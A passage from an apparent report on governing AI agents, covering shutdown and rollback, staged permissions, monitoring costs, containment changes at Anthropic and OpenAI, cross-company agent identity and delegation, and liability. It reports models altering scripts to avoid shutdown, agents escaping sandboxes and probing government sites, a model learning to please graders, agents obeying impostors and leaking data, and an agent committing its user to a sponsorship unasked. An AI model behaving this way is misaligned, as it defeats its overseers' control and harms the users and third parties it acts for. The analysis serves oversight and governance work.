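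Shavit and colleagues also want agents to treat a request to shut down as more important than any other goal. A company shouldn't rely on this. OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025) reports that in controlled tests, two OpenAI models changed scripts to avoid being shut down, though the models are old and the tests were artificial. A company can also withdraw an agent's login, which works whether or not the agent accepts being shut down, provided the agent can't restore it.

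### Rollback, review and wider permissions

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. The company can restore last night's accounts if it keeps a copy that the agent can't reach. PocketOS lost backups that its agent could reach. Restoring the accounts doesn't bring back money that has left the bank. Before deployment, the company should practise a rollback on test data and list the actions that the rollback would not reverse.

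Incident reviewers then work out how the action got through. If the agent paid an invoice twice, they need to know why the payment program accepted the second payment, whether an alert went off, who saw it and what they did. They also check the inventory for other agents with the same weakness. They should work mainly from the log, not from the agent's own explanation.

The company can give the agent more freedom in stages. For the first month, the agent might only make proposals, while the accounts staff process every invoice as before and compare results. The company could then automatically release the agent's proposed payments to established suppliers, up to $500 each at first and later up to $2,000.

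A short trial without errors is only weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent invoices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 invoices without an error, the company can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%, which could still mean one bad payment a day. After 3,000 invoices without an error, which takes 30 working days, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or one bad payment every ten days.

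This calculation assumes that future invoices resemble those in the trial. It is a poor guide to how the agent will handle a clever fraud that did not occur in the trial, or how it will behave once it has new tools. A new model version can also behave differently, so the company should repeat at least part of the trial when the supplier replaces the model.

An organisation must also be able to reduce an agent's freedom after granting it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused that access when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. The trial worked as it should have, because the failures appeared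 while few people were using the model.

### What Anthropic changed

The break-ins of summer 2026 led Anthropic and OpenAI to tighten control over their own agents. Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. When it described the changes on 31 August, most training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending human review.

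Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It added a monitor that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and to stop and report if it succeeds.

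Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal uses of its leading models as agents. It also began building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Since April, it had been reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless someone permits it. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work.

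Anthropic had also rolled back a model's training. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to please graders. It resumed training from an earlier copy and changed the training environments.

These are mostly announced measures, and there is less evidence of their effects. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox, or isolated test environment, to reach outside systems. Models had exploited several configuration mistakes but compromised nothing outside. The finding is reassuring about the sandboxes, but it does not measure how many escape attempts the new monitor would catch.

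Anthropic did not discover July's false police tip until late September, weeks after announcing the wider monitoring. In October, it cut off all live web access for its internal evaluations, which suggests it no longer thought the August measures were enough.

### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated risky work more strictly, designed its networks so that a single breach would not open a path to the internet, and began monitoring more of its training runs.

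On 20 September, soon after these upgrades, a research model trying to answer a question found a gap in the filtering of web addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) therefore describes the upgrades as insufficient.

The monitoring worked better than the containment. According to TechSpot, an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken days to link its agents to the break-in. But when the automatic stop failed in September, the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. An agent making 300 tool calls an hour would make about 90 in the first 18 minutes and another 750 before someone stopped it.

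OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing other incidents involving government websites. Instead of resuming training of the model that had escaped, OpenAI planned a new run. The pause has since ended, but the company expects to pause again as AI develops.

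OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline training environments that the company tests by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks. Finding such weaknesses before training resumes is useful, but the tests can't show that none remain.

In November, OpenAI also announced a central system for tracking and stopping its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that a job needs permission each time it requests more output from the model. Once someone marks the job for stopping, the system refuses the next request. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions.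 If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests, which is safer for research than for an agent helping in an emergency.

An agent making 300 tool calls an hour can make about three more in 35 seconds. But those 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could make 300 calls in that hour, so faster decisions would now help far more than a faster switch. Blocking the model's output also does not by itself stop a program the agent has already started.

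OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any leading training run of this kind. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" in September, and by November it had introduced its own safety cases. The reviews will have a measurable effect if OpenAI delays or changes a model because of them.

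### Can control cost more than the agent saves?

An agent is worth using only if it saves more time and money than it takes to control. If an employee spends three minutes rechecking each of the 100 invoices, the work takes 5 hours a day instead of 6 hours and 40 minutes. The company saves only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, and it still has to pay for the agent.

The result is much better if people concentrate on the difficult cases. Suppose they spend ten minutes on each of eight exceptions and four minutes on each of five invoices picked at random. That takes 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, so the company saves five hours. In return, it accepts the risk of letting the payment program act on the other 87 invoices before anyone sees them.

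Much of the remaining work takes the same time however many invoices the agent handles. If the company spends 150 hours setting up credentials, limits, tests and a way to stop the agent, and the agent saves five hours a day, it recovers that time in 30 working days. A company with ten such invoices a day would save half an hour a day and need 300 working days. For a task that small, the objection is often right, and the company should use simpler software or keep the work with its staff.

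Monitoring has proved cheaper than Shavit and colleagues feared. They warned that checking everything with a second copy of the same model could at least double the cost of running an agent. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, although this varies widely. A firm that skips monitoring can still undercut one that pays for it, and may do so for years without consequences if serious failures are rare.

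The larger drawback of limiting an agent is the work it can no longer do. For example, an invoice agent that can't email suppliers can't settle a disputed price. The organisation needs to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each new permission separately, because asking a supplier for a missing document is very different from agreeing to a higher price.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think no benefit can justify giving an AI agent full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools, and above that, whole sequences of steps. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code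 beyond any limits people set in advance.

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that risks to people grow with each level of autonomy, and that risks to safety are the most worrying because a loss of life can't be reversed. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. People recognised the error by comparing different warning systems. An agent with the power to respond by itself might have acted before they did. The paper therefore recommends agents that are only partly autonomous, so that people keep some control.

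One objection is that harm depends on an agent's access as well as its autonomy. An agent that can write any code on a sealed computer can do little damage, while a simple script with the password to a company's records can erase them. Having people present is also not a dependable safeguard by itself, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. These points weaken the claim that every increase in autonomy makes an agent more dangerous. But they do not justify full autonomy as Mitchell and her co-authors define it, because a sealed computer is a limit people set in advance.

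The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case against building fully autonomous agents, but also make it harder to put into practice. Nobody at OpenAI decided to build an agent without limits, but in July and September its agents got past the limits they had. A rule against building fully autonomous agents therefore has to cover how well the limits hold, not just what the developer intended. For the invoice company, this means the agent must never be able to raise its own spending cap, add a supplier to the file or restore a login that someone has withdrawn.

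## How can agents from different organisations deal with each other safely?

A company can cap its own agent's spending, read its log and withdraw its login, but it can't do any of this to a supplier's agent. When a factory's buying agent negotiates with a supplier's selling agent, each company sees only its own agent's work and the messages it receives from the other. If the selling agent misstates how many parts are in stock, the factory can end the negotiation, but it can't halt that agent or read its instructions.

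An agent may also not know who is entitled to instruct it. Requests for a discount, a new delivery address or a copy of last year's contract all reach it as text. An employee would recognise a manager's voice or ask in person, but the agent may have only a display name to identify the sender.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this weakness in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email and a computer's command line. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine with unrestricted access to tools. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to trick or break the agents.

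One researcher told an agent belonging to someone else that time was running out and asked it for a list of all emails since the day before. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher also asked for the text, the agent handed over nine other people's emails. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but forwarded the email with the number included when the researcher asked for the whole email. The agents carried out most requests that did not look harmful, whoever made them.

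In another test, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to the name of the agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. There, the agent accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

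The agent could evidently check an ID, but nothing made it do so every time. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but a supplier's order system couldn't use a Discord ID to identify the owner.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's own security advice, which is to keep untrusted people away from the channels an agent listens to. A private assistant can be set up that way, but a selling agent can't because it has to deal with strangers.

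### Who is calling, and for whom?

An agent identifier is a verifiable label that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main choices in designing one: which of the agent's actions carry the label, who can see it, and whether it names a particular agent or only shows that an AI agent is involved. A request to an order system could carry the label in its header, which adds almost no overhead. A label in ordinary text or images is easier to remove.

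A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), argues for giving each running copy of an agent its own label, much as each aircraft has its own tail number. Two copies of the same model can work for different companies with different tools, so one can learn little about either copy from the model's name. The label could also link subagents to the agent that created them. Existing labels are poorly suited to these purposes because a login token usually works with only one service, and an internet address can change or be shared by several users.

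The label is useful in a dispute only if it leads to a person or company that can be held responsible for the agent. Chan and his co-authors call this identity binding. Someone verifies the owner's legal identity and then links it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it only for good reason, as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

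An identifier can also carry certificates, such as one stating that the agent deletes confidential data after a negotiation. A certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification.

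### Proof of what the owner allowed

A supplier that knows it is dealing with the factory's agent still doesn't know what the factory has allowed that agent to buy. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove it. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the web standards that let a calendar service read someone's flight bookings without knowing their airline password. For the factory, the process would go as follows:

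1. The purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users. The provider issues a token, a small digital record, that identifies the manager.
2. The manager registers the agent with the provider. A second token describes the agent.
3. The manager signs a third token, the delegation. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where others can check whether the manager has withdrawn it.
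4. The agent shows the tokens to the supplier. The supplier's software verifies them and compares the order with the stated limits before accepting it.

The signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check, so the agent can't write itself a larger allowance unless it has access to the manager's key.

Ordinary software can enforce "no more than $10,000" but not "don't overpay". South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the manager's plain-language instructions into exact rules, which the manager reviews before signing. They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as files, accounts and money, because these are easier to list than every task an agent might attempt.

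Telling the other side about an agent's limits also lets it involve a person when the agent can't do something. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text but logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a video assessment, the agent leaves the video out of its diagnosis, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the credentials had included the text-only limit, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

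Signed delegation would have stopped the researcher who posed as an agent's owner, if the agent's software had required a signature before changing its settings. It would not by itself have protected the 124 email records, because the agent involved was authorised to open the mailbox and a stranger persuaded it to misuse that access. To prevent this, the mail system would also have to check, for every email request, who the agent was acting for.

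### What a common protocol guarantees

Agents from different companies also need a common format for their messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how a model connects to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardises messages between agents and sends them over HTTP, the same system that carries web pages. With these protocols, a factory doesn't need to write new software for every supplier.

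This kind of protocol guarantees that the recipient can read a message, but not that the message is true or that the sender was allowed to send it. In January 2025, South and colleagues considered MCP extremely useful but noted that it covered communication and optional access controls, not identity more broadly. MCP has since gained a standard login procedure, but a valid login does not show that the factory wants this particular order.

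The two sides may also understand the same message differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things to two companies even when both fill it in correctly. Messages can also contain hidden instructions, and a protocol delivers these messages as reliably as any others. The paper cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions that other agents would obey.

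*Provable Authority* (2026) describes three newer payment protocols that go further. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a specific transaction and returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify an agent, and a protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe standardises checkout.

### An order for 400 valves

Suppose the factory needs 400 valves, which usually cost $18 each, or $7,200 in total. On Monday, the manager signs a delegation that lets the buying agent order valves from any of three suppliers. The agent may pay up to $20 a valve and $10,000 in total, and its authority ends on Friday at 5 p.m.

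*Impersonation.* A fraudster's agent contacts a supplier in the factory's name and orders 400 valves on credit for delivery to a warehouse across town. The supplier's software rejects the order because it doesn't come with a delegation signed with the factory's key. The factory has to check the supplier in the same way, or a fake supplier could take its money. Someone who had stolen the manager's key would pass the check, so the factory needs a quick way to cancel a key as well as short expiry dates.

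*Excess authority.* The buying agent tries to order 600 valves at $18 each. The total of $10,800 exceeds its limit, so the supplier's software rejects the order. A limit that changes during the negotiation is harder to enforce. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises days later that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. A signature check would not catch this, because the old authorisation was genuine. Either the agent or the supplier's software has to check that the authorisation is still current when the deal closes.

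*A bad price.* The selling agent says that valves are scarce and asks for $25 each, for a total of exactly $10,000. The buyer is genuine and the total is within its authority, so only the $20 cap on the price per valve prevents the sale. At $19.50 each, the sale could go through, and the factory would pay $600 more than usual. Identifiers and signatures don't show whether a price is fair. A quote from a second supplier could help show this, and a cooling-off period could give the manager a day to check the price and cancel.

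The supplier accepts an order for $7,200, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent orders again. Both orders are under $10,000 and carry a valid signature. If each authorisation works only once, the supplier's software will reject the second order. But the agent might request a new authorisation, or turn to another supplier that doesn't know about the first sale. Then only a running total would show that the factory was about to spend $14,400. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. The factory is well placed to do this because, unlike its suppliers, it can see all of its orders.

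### When the deal goes wrong

Suppose the agents agreed on "delivery by Friday" but the valves arrive on Monday. The factory took "delivery" to mean arrival at its gate, and the supplier took it to mean departure from the warehouse. To settle the dispute, the companies need a record of what their agents agreed.

Each company's log covers only its side of an interaction. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign its part of the record and that a shared log, which neither can secretly alter, join the parts. A signature shows that a company stands by its record, but the record could still be false. Two signed records that match are much stronger evidence, because both companies would have had to falsify them in the same way.

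The record may show only that both agents wrote "delivery", not what each meant by it. Reid and colleagues therefore want trading partners to define such words beforehand, name an arbitrator, and agree on what counts as evidence and how long either side has to cancel. An arbitrator works at human speed, which is fast enough for a dispute over late valves but too slow for an agent that places a wrong order every minute.

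Deposits and escrow reduce what either side can lose in the meantime. In escrow, a third party holds the $7,200 until the valves arrive. Software can release the money automatically, but Chan and colleagues note that the software needs a reliable source of information about the physical world. If the factory's own agent reports whether the valves arrived, the factory could keep them and deny receiving them. A courier's signed delivery record would be more reliable.

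Some mistakes can be undone. A bank can void a fraudulent payment, and a supplier can cancel an order it has not shipped. Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals could make companies careless about supervising their agents, and that merchants can't plan if customers often cancel. They suggest insurance where the agent's user pays part of each loss. If the factory had to pay the first $500 of every reversed order, it would still have a reason to supervise its agent.

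Reputation can discourage bad conduct when the parties expect to trade again. A supplier that ships late loses points, and other buyers' agents see its score. But a dishonest supplier can create several agents that praise one another, which is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook had over 1.5 million agents, while researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. If every agent's identifier leads to a verified owner, a reputation system can count 88 reviews from one owner as one. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when summarising feedback about an agent. They found no reputation system in use that deals with both problems.

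A company that encounters a dangerous agent also needs somewhere to report it. Such reports matter most for agents that people run on their own computers, where no AI company can see what they do. In 2025, Chan and colleagues found that the public reporting systems did not oblige any government or company to respond. They also worry about large numbers of false reports, because agents can write convincing ones with little effort.

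### The Australian framework

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. The report sorts deployments into three tiers by how much shared governance two interacting agents can rely on. For each risk, it lists possible controls and who can apply them.

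| Tier | Risks that become important | Some of the controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Singular*: one organisation governs every agent | Misread messages, errors that spread, agreement on a wrong answer | Fixed forms for messages, a mix of models, a check of the final result against the original task | That organisation |
| *Federated*: several organisations accept shared rules | Words with two meanings, bluffing, price collusion, overuse of shared resources | Human approval of large deals, agreed definitions, joint tests, shared identity checks and logs | Each organisation for its own agents; the parties to the agreement and the operator of the shared platform for the rest |
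| *Open*: no common authority | Fake identities, poisoned public tools, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown | Narrow permissions, distrust of every outside agent, signed tools, public identity services | Each organisation for its own agents; for much of the rest, nobody yet |

The risks accumulate from one tier to the next. If a company's own agents misread one another, they will also misread a supplier's agents, and those errors will be harder to trace.

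The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary for businesses, gives an example of the first tier from a public experiment in which agents shared a file system. One agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that somebody's data had been corrupted and put all their effort into recovering it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. An organisation could have prevented this on its own, for instance by having an orchestrator keep the agents on their task, or recovered from it by restoring an earlier state.

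In the second tier, a company needs help from others. If a malicious instruction spreads from one company's agent to the next, the factory can filter incoming messages and limit its own agent's permissions. It needs a trading agreement to make its suppliers test their agents for the same weakness. Only the operator of the shared platform can confine the agents to monitored channels, or tag each piece of data with its origin so that investigators can trace the instruction to its source.

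A company can do almost nothing alone about some second-tier risks. Reid and colleagues describe an insurance market where thousands of customers use agents to find the cheapest policy. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it. It then raises the price to slow the rush, and they all move to the next insurer, which does the same. These swings happen even though no agent has made a mistake. The market operator could reduce them by delaying each switch or by pausing the market automatically, as stock exchanges do.

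Companies in the third tier have two main options. They can give the agent a job so narrow that a hostile stranger could do little harm, for example by letting it answer questions from a product catalogue but not grant refunds. Or they can let a more capable agent deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards, if there is a trustworthy way to check that they do.

Reid and colleagues also warn that a company can change tiers without noticing. A customer-service agent built for human customers is in the first tier as long as people write to it. Once customers send their own agents, the company is dealing with agents it does not govern, and its earlier tests may no longer apply.

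The framework is most useful for finding controls that a company has assumed someone else is providing. It is less useful for choosing between controls, because it does not rank them by cost or estimate how many failures each would prevent. It presents the controls as options. Much of its evidence on how agents treat each other comes from simulations. It also leaves out cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. A supplier that deals with strangers has to plan for those cases, and deposits and arbitrators exist largely because of them.

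### Early adoption

Few companies had agents that bargained with other companies' agents by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that most agents worked inside one organisation or did narrow jobs for outsiders, such as answering routine questions. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. These findings come from a small group of firms, so they indicate a pattern but not exactly how common it is.

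Payments are further along. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for customers of two large banks. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can each see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar services at about the same time. Card companies had a head start because they already verify their customers and run a dispute procedure, so they only had to add the agent.

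The technical formats for verifiable identity credentials are mature, and in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on standards for agents, with identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. But no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare issuing them to issuing the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, which became almost universal after a free service, Let's Encrypt, began issuing certificates automatically. They found nobody with the funding and standing to do the same for agents.

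### Privacy and the power of the registry

If an agent books someone's medical appointments, pays their bills and writes their letters, a record of its actions reveals a lot about that person's life. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *Visibility into AI Agents* that governments or AI companies could use such records for surveillance. They recommend collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and giving each party only the information it needs. Shared records could also expose business secrets. For example, a shared log of the factory's orders could reveal one supplier's prices to another.

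Some credentials partly resolve this conflict by letting an agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. For example, it could prove that the factory can afford the order without revealing how much money the factory has. This works well for routine checks. It helps less when an investigator doesn't yet know which facts matter, so somebody would still have to keep fuller records and decide who may open them.

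The operator of the main agent registry would gain considerable power. It could see who trades with whom, charge for entry, or refuse to recognise a rival's identifiers. Chan and colleagues liken this to restaurants that can't move their Yelp reviews to Google. A bad system could also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide, because networks couldn't verify one another's routing information. A safer version of the routing system exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

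Companies could avoid a central registry by issuing credentials that anyone can check directly. But a company then has no reliable way to tell everyone when it withdraws one. Current systems handle this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months. A few competing registries that must recognise one another's identifiers may be a better compromise. The EU already imposes a similar duty on large messaging services.

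### Agents that stay anonymous

Identifiers are of little use until many others use them. A supplier that requires them too early will turn away customers, and a buyer gains nothing from an identifier that no supplier reads. But a system for monitoring an agent and intervening, or for reversing its mistakes, is useful to a company immediately, so Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources might start with such systems. They expect large platforms to drive the adoption of identifiers, because a platform can require all its users to adopt them at the same time.

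Suppliers can also give honest buyers a reason to identify their agents without making identification compulsory. An anonymous agent might see only the public price list and have to pay in advance, while an identified one could negotiate and buy on credit. These restrictions would limit the damage an anonymous fraudster could do. But an agent can pose as a person on the ordinary website, and agents are increasingly able to solve the puzzles meant to keep software out.

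*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that carries no identifier. A company affected by the agent places distinctive text, called a marker here, where the agent will read it. The AI company that runs the agent can then search its records for the marker and find the account responsible. In tests on real agents, simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. For owners who try to evade detection, the researchers designed markers that depend on meaning rather than exact wording. These still worked after paraphrasing, and filtering them out also made the agent worse at its task.

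This method needs no universal registry and reveals an owner only after something has gone wrong. But it works only if the AI company keeps searchable records and is willing to help. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no such records, so a supplier dealing with an unknown agent should still ask for payment before shipping the valves.

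## Who answers for what an agent does?

An identifier can let an injured company trace an agent to its owner, but it doesn't settle whether the owner should pay. The owner may have given a sensible instruction to an agent that a second company built on a third company's model. The agent can't pay, because it owns nothing and no court can summon it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a US law firm's guide, describes responsibility as unsettled in the United States. It suggests asking which person or company was best placed to prevent the harm.

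### A sponsorship bought overnight

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

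Five kinds of party can contribute to a loss like this, and each can point to another.

| Party | What it could foresee | What it could do beforehand | Whom it can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Agents sometimes exceed their instructions | Train the model to ask before it commits money | The deployer, which chose the tools and permissions |
| Maker of a tool, such as an email connector | An email can contain a promise to pay | Offer a setting that lets an agent draft but not send | The deployer, which switched sending on |
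| Deployer of the finished agent | The agent could negotiate with nobody watching | Block any financial commitment until the user confirms it | The developer, whose model misjudged the task |
| User | The agent would contact strangers overnight | Forbid it to spend money | The deployer, which set no limit |
| Infrastructure provider | Very little about this particular deal | Suspend an account after a complaint | Everyone who could read the messages |

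All these excuses are partly true. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem": control, knowledge and responsibility are spread among so many parties that nobody sees the whole risk. The developer can't anticipate every combination of tools, and the deployer can't inspect the model. An infrastructure provider can also play a larger part than one did in Davos. PocketOS's hosting company, for example, carried out a deletion immediately.

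In the Davos case, the deployer could probably have prevented the loss most easily, because a block on unconfirmed payments works whatever the model does. Yao would consider liability for the developer, the tool provider or the deployer if the agent could make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The user would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts without restrictions.

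The party at fault may not be the one that pays. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a user who pays $50 a month could recover at most $600 of a $31,000 loss. The cap does not bind people who never signed the contract, but they would have to prove their own claim against a company they have never dealt with.

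### Blaming the nearest person

When a loss has many causes, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects a technological system that the operator had little control over.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. The control room also had no indicator for a valve that a worker had wrongly left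 closed two days earlier. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Newspaper headlines still blamed the accident on "human error".

The operators made mistakes, and Elish does not deny it. But blaming only them draws attention away from the badly designed control room and the decision to keep running, so the next operators may face the same problems.

An approval prompt can put an office worker in a similar position. Suppose a clerk approves 200 of an agent's payment proposals a day, and one is fraudulent. The log shows the clerk's name next to the payment. It may not show that the prompt left out the supplier's new bank account, or that a manager expected all 200 answers by noon. The clerk made the mistake, but the company could have predicted it, because people miss most of the dangerous requests in long runs of prompts.

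### Does a named owner help?

Giving every agent a named owner could solve this problem or make it worse. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes the best argument for naming one, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has nobody in that role, and a named owner would fill it.

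But officeholders also have powers, which an agent's owner may lack. An employee who owns 30 agents and has no other work can spend only 16 minutes of an eight-hour day on each. If that employee can't refuse a launch, narrow an agent's permissions or halt it without asking, the company has only decided in advance whom to blame.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, divides responsibility for risk among several people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that model providers must assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that the rest is effective (assurance). Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that only uses agents could apply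 the same principle on a smaller scale. The head of accounts could own the invoice agent, with the power to stop it, while someone from another department checks the controls.

Requiring the owner to explain and repair a failure gives the company a reason to learn from it, but an owner who expects to lose their job over any failure has a reason to hide it. The company, rather than the owner, should normally compensate outsiders, because it chose to use the agent and keeps the savings.

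### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as a broker who sells a client's house. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. One, the principal, agrees that the other, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

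Software is not a person and can't give legal consent. The published version of *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement that computer programs are "at present" the "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", meaning tools. The words "at present" leave room for change, and some scholars already argue that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a business uses it like one.

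That change could harm the people it is meant to protect. A principal is generally not liable when an agent exceeds the authority the principal gave it or appeared to give it. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman's objection that agency law therefore stops being useful when an AI system acts beyond its user's direction. If the law treated the Davos agent as a legal agent, Heyneman could argue that it had no authority to buy a sponsorship. The organisers could sue a human agent who had exceeded their authority, but they could not recover their loss from a program, because it has no money.

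Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* considers how agency law could adapt to AI over time. Desai and Riedl (2026) see less need for such changes, because ordinary software design already addresses several of agency law's concerns, and arguably controls agents better than the law controls people. A supplier's server, for example, can reject an order above a set limit whatever the buyer's agent attempts, but only if someone thought to program that limit.

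### Negligence and defective products

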